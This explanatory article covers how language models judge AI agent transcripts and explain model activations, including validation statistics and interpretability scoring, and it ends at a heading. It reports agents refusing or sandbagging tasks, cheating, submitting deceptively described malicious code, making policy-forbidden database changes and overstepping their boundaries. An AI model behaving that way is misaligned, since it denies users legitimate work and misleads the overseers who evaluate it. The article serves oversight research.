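# When language models that analyse AI transcripts report patterns that are not there

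## What language models are asked to find in transcripts, and how they go wrong

An AI agent used in a METR investigation to compare two sets of transcripts reported several differences that did not exist, according to a footnote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. A transcript is the record of one run of an AI model: the instructions it received, the messages and reasoning it wrote, the tools it called (such as a web browser or a program that executes code) and what those tools returned.

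Researchers read transcripts to learn why an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in a loop with tools, succeeded or failed. A score shows only how often it did. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives bugs and refusals as reasons for failure that may not reflect what the model can do.

Language models now do more and more of this reading. A model analyst is any language model that draws findings from transcripts, from other data or from another model's internal workings. The main reason to use one is that transcripts are long. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, allowed agents up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each attempt at a cybersecurity puzzle, and their analysis database held 1,247 transcripts. At roughly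 three quarters of an English word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 125 hours to read one transcript of that maximum length. METR had around 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long.

Keyword search is cheaper, but it misses too much. Dubois and colleagues first tried to count how often agents had refused their task by searching for phrases such as "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but could not give a reliable count, because models refuse in varied language and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword.

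### Three jobs

A judge, also called an autograder or LLM scanner, gives a transcript or an answer a label or score. The judge that Dubois and colleagues built for refusals chooses among four labels: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent balks but makes meaningful progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it refuses persistently and never attempts the task). After some models abandoned a puzzle and declared it unsolvable, the researchers rewrote the definition of indirect refusal to include this behaviour, so the right label for a transcript can depend on a sentence in the judge's instructions.

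A summariser describes a whole set of transcripts, and a comparer describes how two sets differ. Such sets often exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, even when each transcript fits. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the work between models. Some read a sample and propose hypotheses, and others test each hypothesis on every transcript. One representative finding is that in 94 of 112 transcripts where agents used Python on a set of expert-level exam questions and got the answer wrong, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics. A comparer's task can be smaller. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a model typically reads twenty paired samples of two models' responses and describes how they differ.

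An explainer describes in words what a part of another model, or one of its activations, represents. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer, or stage of processing, while reading one token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to decode. A single number tends to help represent many unrelated things, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to break up the activation first.

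This is a network that learns to reproduce an activation after passing it through a middle layer, which may be tens of thousands or even millions of units wide. With that much room it could simply copy its input. To prevent this, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains, training pushes the network to use very few units at a time. The result approximates the activation *h* as a weighted sum:

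*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is one of the model's features, a fixed list of numbers that the network has learned. Each *f* measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present, and for any one token nearly every *f* is zero.

Features come without names, so researchers collect snippets of text on which a feature is active and ask an explainer what the snippets have in common. In an example from Google DeepMind (2024), a feature responded to "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and to "socks" in "knock their socks off", and so seemed to be about idioms. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) presents a framework that does this labelling at a scale no team of people could match. A newer kind of explainer, the natural language autoencoder, writes a description of the activation directly, without using features.

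### Four kinds of spurious finding

A finding is spurious when an analyst reports content, a pattern, a difference or a cause that the data do not support. It helps to separate these four kinds, because a check that catches one often misses another. The examples of each come from an invented set of 200 transcripts of agents fixing software bugs, 100 from model A and 100 from model B.

The simplest error is to report content that is not in the text. For example, a judge might report that the agent deleted a test file when no command in the transcript deletes anything. Specific, fluent claims with no basis in the input are called confabulations. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges sometimes make them, and advise forcing the judge to cite the relevant section, for instance by line number, so that someone can check it. Explainers also confabulate. Anthropic shows one claiming that a text contained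 the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. A reader can catch that error by looking at the text, but a false claim about a model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no passage to check.

A model's labels have to be checked against the text it was given, not against outside facts. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models short texts about people who shared a name with a celebrity. Some texts left out the person's occupation, age and country, and mentioned only that they had joined a community choir, for example. The correct label was then "cannot determine". One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, filled in the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did when the same text carried an unrelated, non-famous name. Of the labels it supplied from memory, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so a fact-checker with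 an encyclopedia would have passed nearly all of them. This happened only when the text left the information out, and no model did it when the text contradicted the celebrity's biography. Transcripts also leave out a lot, including why an agent did what it did, so I expect something similar there, though the experiment used only short texts about people.

Models can also misread passages that exist and are cited correctly. In another invented example, an agent writes "I could hard-code the expected answer, but that would be cheating", and then fixes the bug properly. The judge labels the run as cheating and quotes the first half of the sentence. The quotation is accurate, so finding the error requires reading the surrounding text with a clear definition of cheating. Misreadings can be too lenient as well. METR describes an analysis agent that reported another agent's malicious code submission,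 which had an innocuous description, without making clear that the behaviour was deceptive.

An analyst can read every passage correctly and still report a pattern across transcripts that is not in the data. In an invented case, an analyst reads ten transcripts from each of two models and reports that model B apologises more often before giving up, quoting three genuine apologies. In the whole collection, however, 31 of model A's transcripts and 30 of model B's contain apologies. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* that striking examples of a behaviour do not establish a pattern. They start from a hypothesis that denies the pattern, such as that a model asked for images of cats in kitchens makes the cats orange at least 40% of the time. They count the pattern as discovered only if a statistical test on the model's outputs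 rejects that hypothesis. An analyst can check for this kind of error by counting on transcripts it did not use to form its hypothesis, but not by rereading the examples it quoted. The more hypotheses it has tried, the stricter its standard of evidence needs to be, because some are likely to look good by luck.

Counting how often a pattern occurs still does not show why it occurs. Suppose failed runs contain long error logs twice as often as successful ones, and a summariser concludes that the logs distract the agent. The count is correct, but in this case harder bugs produce both more errors and more failures, so shortening the logs would not help. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. They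 want researchers to restore the agent's situation partway through the run, change only the part of its history suspected of causing the failure, and let the same agent continue.

Their own cautionary example comes from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs for studying attacks on agents. Among the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% had reached the agent through responses from services. This does not show that agents handle such responses badly, because 84.6% of all the classified tasks delivered the attack by that route. After adjustment for the type of behaviour and attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, where 1 means no difference, and its interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data could not show an effect in either direction.

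Rerunning an agent accurately is also hard, because a saved state can leave out something that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of a model. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time, because the copies left out the position of the random number generator. The divergence disappeared once the researchers saved that as well.

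Most causal claims about agents rest on reading transcripts alone, and the early results were poor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, built from expert-annotated failures of 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2%. Stronger models may well do better, but they would still be inferring a cause from a single run.

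### Ground truth, false positives and precision

Measuring how often an analyst errs requires ground truth, meaning correct labels to compare with its own. A program or one careful person can supply these labels when the question is objective, such as whether a tool call succeeded. For harmfulness or tone, Dubois and colleagues recommend several human raters, who will often disagree. Wang and Song avoided the problem by writing texts for which only one label could be right. For an explainer, there may be no ground truth. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their tool sometimes reports that a model suspects it is being tested, and nobody can observe what the model believes to check such a report.

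When ground truth is available, the two most important measures are the false positive rate and precision, which are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the pattern that the analyst reports as having it. Precision is the share of reported cases that are real. Suppose agents cheated in 20 of 1,000 runs, and a judge flags 18 of those 20 along with 49 of the 980 honest runs. Its false positive rate is only 5% (49/980), but its precision is about 27% (18/67), so nearly three out of four flagged runs are honest. If agents had cheated in half of the runs, a judge with the same error rates would have a precision of about 95%. Safety researchers often care about rare behaviours, and for these, even a judge with a low false positive rate can be wrong about most of the cases it reports.

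The usual measure for lists of discovered patterns is the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported discoveries that are false, averaged over repetitions of the procedure. It is roughly one minus precision. Madras and colleagues measured it for several existing methods that use language models to discover behaviours in other models, and found rates between 0.4 and 0.95. Adding a statistical test on fresh outputs brought the rate down to around their target of 0.1, but with the same number of queries it also lost 36% of the true discoveries on average.

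### Three views of a credible finding

Researchers disagree about when to trust a language model's analysis of transcripts. Some rely on agreement with human readers. If the model's labels match those of careful people, they think its labels on the remaining transcripts deserve similar trust. Others rely on prediction, and consider an explanation of a feature good if a reader who has only the explanation can predict where the feature will be active in new text. A third group thinks neither test is enough without a null comparison, which means running the same analysis where the pattern is absent and measuring how often the model reports it anyway.

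These views differ on five questions. Can a false explanation of a model's internals still get a high score? Do several judges cancel out one another's errors, or do they make the same ones? Do models used as analysts find what the questioner expects? Do labelling errors change a study's conclusion, and can statistical methods correct for them? And can people check a model's analysis of thousands of transcripts, when they used the model because they could not read that many themselves?

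## The view that agreement with human readers makes a model a usable analyst

Researchers who rely on agreement treat a judge as a measuring instrument, which can be useful without being perfect as long as its users know how often it errs and in which direction. They find this out by labelling a sample of transcripts by hand, and can then allow for the judge's known errors when they interpret its results on thousands of others. Human readers make mistakes too, and most of those transcripts would go unread without a judge.

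The fullest guide to this approach comes from Dubois and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, METR, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several other organisations. CAISI had already built tools of this kind to find agents that cheated on its evaluations. Evaluators need such tools more as agents work for longer, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

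An earlier case study by the UK AI Security Institute shows what evaluators can miss if they look only at scores. Nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity puzzles ten times each, producing 6,390 transcripts. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, often by typing an apology into the tool for submitting answers. Evaluators therefore could not tell from its pass rate whether it was able to solve those puzzles. The researchers could count these refusals with a keyword search because the model kept using nearly the same words. Other models gave up less plainly, such as by declaring the task impossible or asking the user for more information, and the researchers used GPT-4.1 to find those messages. They only spot-checked its labels, and wrote that statistical validation would have been better.

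### Seven steps, from a question to a count

Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps and illustrate each with their judge for refusals. They built the judge in Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that can run judges on thousands of transcripts in parallel. UK AISI developed the tool with Meridian Labs.

The first step is to state the purpose of the analysis. The researchers had tested agents on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles in which an agent searches for a hidden string of text, and wanted to know whether anything had invalidated the scores. In the second step, they put the transcripts into a database, removed empty and incomplete runs, and checked that every model had the same number of attempts at each evaluation.

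Next, Dubois and colleagues read some transcripts themselves. Scores had been unexpectedly low, so they looked at failed attempts and found agents that declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They also suggest reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. The fourth step is to turn a broad question into one that can be answered from a transcript. They replaced "Why did the agent fail?" with a question about refusals and listed signs to look for, such as explicit apologies and drifting off the topic.

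The fifth step is to build the judge. Keyword search had proved unreliable, so the researchers wrote the four categories of refusal and asked a model to choose among them. They considered stopping at the first refusal to save money, but an agent can refuse and later comply, so the judge had to read the whole transcript. They tried it on ten transcripts and then on ten more. In some of these runs, the judge carried on with the puzzle instead of grading the agent. They advise telling the judge plainly that its job is to grade, and marking where the transcript begins and ends.

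The sixth step is validation. A single researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand, because the team considered refusal fairly objective. The judge reached an F1 score of 0.998 on the yes-or-no question of whether the agent had refused. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real cases that the judge finds, and its maximum is 1. Across all four categories, 99.0% of the judge's labels were correct. In the last step, the researchers used the judge to count refusals for each model. Researchers can use such results to test statistically whether refusals predict failure, or to identify attempts to run again.

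The validation scores are impressive, but the account of them has gaps. Dubois and colleagues say they validated GPT-5 as the judge, but then attribute the scores to Sonnet 4. They used only one labeller, so they could not measure how often a second person would have disagreed. They also obtained the scores before widening the definition of indirect refusal, a change they decided on while reviewing the validation results. They then compared the revised judge with the same validation set. A fresh sample would have been a fairer test, because the revision was partly fitted to the old one.

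### The errors that each safeguard targets

Written definitions mainly protect against misreading. If the instructions ask only whether an agent "refused", the judge may count giving up halfway as a refusal in one transcript and not in the next. Dubois and colleagues recommend defining every category and giving examples that do and do not belong in it. A judge may also need facts from outside the transcript, such as a task's intended solution when checking for cheating. An "other" category helps with behaviour that nobody foresaw, which the judge would otherwise have to force into the wrong category.

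Requiring the judge to cite passages is meant to guard against confabulation. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* describes how a reader using Inspect Scout can click a reference in the judge's explanation to go straight to the message. This makes invented events easy to catch. Citations help less with misreadings, and they don't help when the judge overlooks something, such as a refusal, because there is no cited passage to check.

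Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used GPT-5 to look for customer-service agents that had completed a task while breaking a rule or misinforming the customer. They read all 131 cases it flagged in a set of airline tasks and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the agent. That is high precision for a hard question, but to learn how many violations GPT-5 missed, people also have to read transcripts it did not flag.

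Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend a stratified validation sample, with transcripts from every group that matters, including each of the judge's labels and the uncertain cases. Rare behaviours are still difficult to check. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs with 20 cheats, the judge flagged 67 runs and missed two cheats. A random sample of 100 of the 933 unflagged runs has only about a 20% chance of including at least one of those two. One remedy is to run a broader judge first. For example, to find agents that cheated by looking up answers, researchers could have it flag every use of the internet, then read those transcripts themselves.

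People who label the validation sample can also be biased. If they see the judge's answer first, they may accept it in doubtful cases, which makes agreement look better than it is. If they know what result the study expects, they may lean towards it. Dubois and colleagues say that raters should ideally know neither, and that researchers who check their own judge should read the transcripts in random order. Meridian Labs, however, lets users of its software add labels while viewing the judge's results, and describes this as a natural way to work. This is convenient for finding a judge's faults, but labels made that way are poor evidence of its accuracy.

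The last safeguard is to validate again after changing the model behind the judge, even if the new model is better. Two models can apply the same written definition differently, so the measured error rate applies only to the model and instructions that were tested.

### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of transcripts on which the judge and a person give the same label. This can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If agents refused in 2% of runs, a judge that never reported a refusal would agree with a careful reader 98% of the time.

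Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each party assigned labels at random but in the same proportions as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose a person and a judge each find refusals in 20 of 100 transcripts, and 15 of those transcripts are the same. They also agree that 75 transcripts contain no refusal, so *P*ₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would say "refusal" in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2) and "no refusal" in 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so *P*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69.

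If each instead finds only five refusals, with no transcripts in common, they still agree on 90 of the 100, but *P*ₑ rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to about −0.05.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rarer kinds of violation. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the low values to the prevalence paradox, which arises when nearly every case is negative, so that a few disagreements are enough to bring kappa down to zero, however high the raw agreement. This explains the low kappa, but agreement on the many uneventful runs is still no evidence that the judge can recognise the rare violations, which are what the benchmark's users want to find.

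### How well judges agree with people on agent transcripts

Confidence in model judges goes back to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots. They reported that the strongest judges of the time agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Those judges compared short chat answers, so the result is weak evidence of whether a current model can follow an agent through hundreds of messages and tool calls. Several studies from 2026 tested this directly, and their results vary widely.

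Agreement between models and human readers is sometimes very good. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to decide whether agents had reached subgoals that the researchers had written in advance, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". For agents running on GPT-5, kappa was 0.84 on 42 subgoals from the airline tasks of tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers. It was 0.92 on 31 subgoals from ToolSandbox, a collection of everyday tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders.

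These samples are small, so if a judge and a person agree on 37 of 40 subgoals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 97%. The uncertainty here is even larger because several subgoals came from the same conversation. Chong and colleagues also counted a case as agreement whenever the human rater found it ambiguous, which can only have raised the scores. Across four agents, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 and was lowest when GPT-4.1 judged an agent that also ran on GPT-4.1.

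*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), which examines how agents do one another favours that bypass the intended workflow, has a more careful design. Two of its authors independently labelled 50 tasks, each from a different transcript, and settled their disagreements without looking at the judge's labels. Kappa was 0.97 for what the agent did with a request, 0.92 for whether the other agent had asked for the favour directly, and 0.83 for whether a favour was requested or volunteered. All three questions are about events visible in the transcript.

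Agreement is usually lower when the question calls for more interpretation. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents that work in teams, four experts labelled transcripts without knowing the model, its score or the judge's label. The judge's kappa with their majority vote ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across four kinds of failure. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other too. They had the most trouble identifying every made-up value in a long chain of deductions, where the answer depends on how strict the reader is.

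The weakest results come from *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), in which GPT-OSS-120B and one person each labelled what agents were doing in 56 steps from eight transcripts. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.11 for grounding. The model found reasoning in 18 steps and the person found it in 8, so a study that used the model's labels would report more than twice as much reasoning as one that used the person's. The model's labels are not safe to use whether this gap comes from the model's errors or from vague categories, and with only one human reader it is hard to know how much each contributes.

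### A judge that passed forbidden actions

The most detailed negative result is also from tau2-bench. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) collected 2,160 conversations in which agents handled requests from airline and retail customers. The agents could change a database, for example by cancelling a booking, but had to follow a written company policy. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini read each conversation and decided whether the agent had succeeded.

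Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, the name of the agent's model or the benchmark's answer key. The sample was stratified, so Im weighted the results to represent the full collection. The judge agreed with the human labels on task correctness 58.4% of the time. A rule that passed every conversation would have agreed with them 56.8% of the time.

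Nearly all of the judge's errors were too lenient. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent had changed the database when the policy required it to refuse, and the judge passed all 11. A conversation can be polite and orderly and still end in a cancellation that the policy forbids. The judge also gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read the same conversation twice. Rerunning a judge can detect random variation, but it cannot reveal an error that the judge makes every time.

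Im then tried stronger judges on the 120 labelled conversations, with the full transcript and with or without the policy document.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people on task correctness | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no policy | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
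| GPT-4.1, with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule, no model | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |

The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol did better without the policy. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. No judge did significantly better than the simple rule, which only compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. Someone has to specify for every task whether a change is needed, and the rule cannot tell whether the agent made the right change.

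Supporters of human agreement can fairly answer that their method worked as intended here. Im's judges had not been through rounds of testing and revision, and 120 human labels were enough to show that these judges were unfit for this question. The results also support the advice to use recent models. They give less support to the advice to give judges more context, since the policy document made the best judge worse. Changing the instructions can evidently matter as much as changing the model, and calls for a new validation.

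People also found some of these questions hard. On task correctness, the two annotators agreed in 84.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.69. On whether the agent had complied with the policy, they agreed in only 65.0%, with a kappa of 0.32. After they met to settle on a clearer criterion and labelled that question again, agreement rose to 74.2%. Kappa fell slightly to 0.31, because both annotators now called more conversations compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance. When careful readers differ this much, a judge's agreement with one of them is weak evidence of its accuracy.

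### What the labels do not cover

Chong et al. and Im both used GPT-4.1 to judge airline conversations from tau2-bench, but they reached opposite conclusions about its reliability. They used different agents and measures of agreement, but their conclusions probably differ mainly because they asked the judge different questions. Chong et al. gave it a written statement of what the agent should have done and had it look for that in the transcript. Im's judge had to work out for itself whether the outcome was right. A good score on the first task would have been a poor guide to performance on the second.

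How researchers divide up a transcript can also affect a judge's reliability. The UK AI Security Institute got more reliable results when its judge read one message at a time than when it read whole transcripts. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate phones, found the opposite. A judge that read the whole run had a kappa of at least 0.64 with each of four annotators, while one that graded step by step had 0.51 to 0.61, mainly because it was more lenient. The tasks may explain the difference. An apology fits in a single message, but whether an agent completed an errand on a phone can depend on the entire run.

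Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that judges detect explicit signs of a behaviour better than subtle ones, and that they work better in some contexts than in others. Showing that a judge accurately detects refusals in cybersecurity puzzles therefore does not show that it can detect refusals in medical conversations, or deception in the same puzzles. Dubois and colleagues also list open questions, including how many transcripts a validation sample needs, how much reliability falls as transcripts get longer, and how best to detect abstract properties such as an agent's awareness that it is being tested.

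Labels on single transcripts also cannot directly test a claim about a whole collection, such as a comparer's report that model B gives up sooner than model A because it is less confident. Researchers can validate a judge that detects giving up and use it to measure when each model gives up, but good agreement with human readers would support only the claim about timing, not the claim that lower confidence explains it.

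## The view that an explanation should be judged by what it predicts

A person can read a transcript and decide whether the agent refused, but nobody can tell what an activation represents by looking at it. People can read the snippets on which a feature is active and guess what they have in common, but they are guessing from the same evidence as the explainer, and there is no known answer against which to check either guess.

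Researchers who rely on prediction judge an explanation of a feature by whether a reader who has seen nothing else can predict how active the feature is on any text. They can check these predictions because anyone who can run the model can record that activity. Anthropic justifies its natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in a similar way. Since it does not know what an activation encodes, it counts an explanation as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

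Judging an explanation by what it predicts seems to remove the need to trust the explainer's prose. Suppose a feature is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and an explainer describes it as "a reluctance to let things end". The description sounds insightful and fits some of the snippets, but a reader who relies on it will wrongly expect the feature to be active in farewells and funeral speeches. A duller, more accurate description would score higher. The score doesn't depend on whether the explainer reasoned carefully or made something up, just as anyone can check a weather forecast without knowing how the forecaster produced it.

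The reader can also be a model, so researchers can test millions of explanations. With a weak reader, a good explanation will usually score too low, which is a safer mistake than scoring too high.

### Simulating a neuron from its description

The first large test of this idea came from OpenAI in May 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied it to neurons, the individual units of a network, rather than to features. They studied GPT-2 XL, a small model even then, and used GPT-4 both to write the explanations and to test them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, known as simulation scoring:

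1. Run the small model on 50,000 pieces of text and record how active the neuron is at each token.
2. Show the explainer the 20 pieces on which the neuron was most active, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give only the explanation to a simulator, a model that predicts how active the neuron will be at each token of some evaluation text.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

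A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all half as large as the real values still score 1. The simulator therefore only has to predict where the neuron is active and where it is more active than elsewhere.

The evaluation text strongly affects an explanation's score. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the mixture as ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Scores on it were higher than on random text alone.

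Most explanations still scored low. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons and reported that more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. It described most of those neurons as not very interesting and the vast majority of the rest as poorly explained. In one layer that Bills and colleagues examined closely, the average score was 0.147. When they searched the same layer for weighted combinations of neurons that were easier to explain, the average rose to 0.718. This suggests that single neurons were part of the problem, which is one reason later researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

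Supporters of judging explanations by their predictions can count these low scores in the method's favour. GPT-4 wrote a fluent explanation for every neuron, and nearly all of them failed the test. A person skimming the explanations would probably have accepted more of them.

The correlation shows only whether the simulator can predict the neuron's activity. It does not show whether the explanation captures what the neuron does for the rest of the network. Bills and colleagues had a more demanding test for this, called ablation scoring, in which they replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and let the model continue:

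ablation score = 1 − *D*ₛᵢₘ / *D*ₘₑₐₙ

Here *D*ₛᵢₘ is how much the model's next-token predictions change when the simulated activations replace the real ones, and *D*ₘₑₐₙ is how much they change when the neuron is fixed at its average. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they are no better a substitute than the average. The score took a lot of compute to calculate, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found tracked it reasonably well.

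### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation needs a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute when a sparse autoencoder has millions of features. It can also score broad explanations too highly. If an explainer describes the feature in the earlier example as "the word 'stop'", a simulator can predict activation on every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed a simpler test in July 2024. It treats an explanation as a classifier, which should pick out the passages that activate a feature and reject the others. The first version, detection, works as follows:

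1. Collect passages on which the feature is active, ranging from weak to strong activations, and passages on which it is not.
2. Give a scoring model the explanation and a mixed batch of passages, and ask which ones activate the feature.
3. Compare its answers with the recorded activations.

The result is usually a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. Guessing gives about 50%.

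The following invented example compares two faulty explanations of the "stop" feature on ten passages. The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The scorer applies both exactly as written.

| Passage | Is the feature active? | Answer from the broad explanation | Answer from the narrow explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't stop now, we're nearly there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
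| I don't stop for lunch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They don't stop calling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rain won't stop | Yes | Yes | No |
| She won't stop until it's finished | Yes | Yes | No |
| We got off at the next stop | No | Yes | No |
| Stop the car | No | Yes | No |
| The museum opens at ten | No | No | No |
| Add two cups of flour | No | No | No |
| He plays the cello | No | No | No |

With the broad explanation, the scorer accepts all five active passages but rejects only three of the five inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 60%) / 2 = 80%. With the narrow explanation, it accepts only three of the five active passages but rejects every inactive one, which also gives 80%. Precision and recall distinguish the two faults. The broad explanation has a precision of 71% (5/7) and a recall of 100%, while the narrow one has a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%.

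The score also depends heavily on which inactive passages are chosen. In this example, the broad explanation would score 100% if two more sentences about flour and cellos replaced "the next stop" and "stop the car". Most passages drawn at random from a large collection don't contain "stop". EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, and suggested taking counterexamples from passages that activate similar features instead.

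The second version, fuzzing, tests whether the explanation identifies the right words. The researchers mark the tokens on which the feature was active, and in other copies they mark the same number of tokens chosen at random. The scorer has to identify the correctly marked copies. If the feature is active on "stop" in "The rain won't stop", for example, a copy with "rain" marked is incorrect. EleutherAI used 70 examples per feature, 50 marked correctly and 20 incorrectly. An explanation that names the right word but misses the context it needs can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so running both tests helps show what is wrong with it.

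Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a later paper from the same group, estimates the cost of scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost about $3,600 with a shortcut that many commercial models do not support, and $18,700 without it.

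Fuzzing and detection, which need less compute than simulation, agree with people about as well as simulation does. Human raters judged explanations of 81 features on a four-point scale, from unrelated to the text to a full description of which tokens were active. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This comparison relies on human judgement, although the method's appeal was that it did not need any. The correlations are moderate, so many explanations that people rate highly receive low scores, or the reverse. In its first tests, EleutherAI found that the scorer was very bad at recognising incorrectly marked examples.

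Some features do badly on every test of this kind because they are easier to understand from what they make a model write. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.6. To handle such cases, the same paper introduced intervention scoring. Researchers strengthen a feature while the model is writing, then measure whether the resulting text makes the explanation less surprising to a scoring model. This still tests prediction, but of a feature's effects rather than the passages that activate it.

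### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe activations

An explanation of a feature is a general claim about many passages. An NLA describes a single activation, so its description should be judged by how well it predicts that activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built their NLAs from two modified copies of the model under study and left the original unchanged.

The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. It is told to write four or five short pieces of text describing what the activation contains. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original activation. The reconstructor receives neither the original text nor the activation, so all its information about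 the particular case comes from the description.

Training has two phases. The first, called the warm start, gives both copies examples to imitate:

1. Cut snippets of text off at random points, and record the activation at the last token of each.
2. Ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read each snippet and list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next.
3. Train the verbaliser to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

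The second phase needs no summaries:

1. Give the verbaliser a new activation *h* and let it write a description.
2. Let the reconstructor turn the description into an estimate *ĥ*.
3. Reward the verbaliser with −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the negative of the squared distance between the two, so that descriptions leading to better estimates become more likely.
4. Adjust the reconstructor so that its estimate for the same description moves closer to *h*, then repeat with more activations.

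The reward doesn't require the description to be readable, or even to relate to what the activation represents. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The warm start prevented this, together with a penalty for moving too far from the style the verbaliser learned from it.

Making the descriptions readable can therefore also bias them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to Claude are deliberately leading, because they ask it to imagine what another model would be thinking, and that this introduces unknown biases. The reward can select among descriptions, but Claude's guesses determined their initial form.

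### The fraction of variance explained

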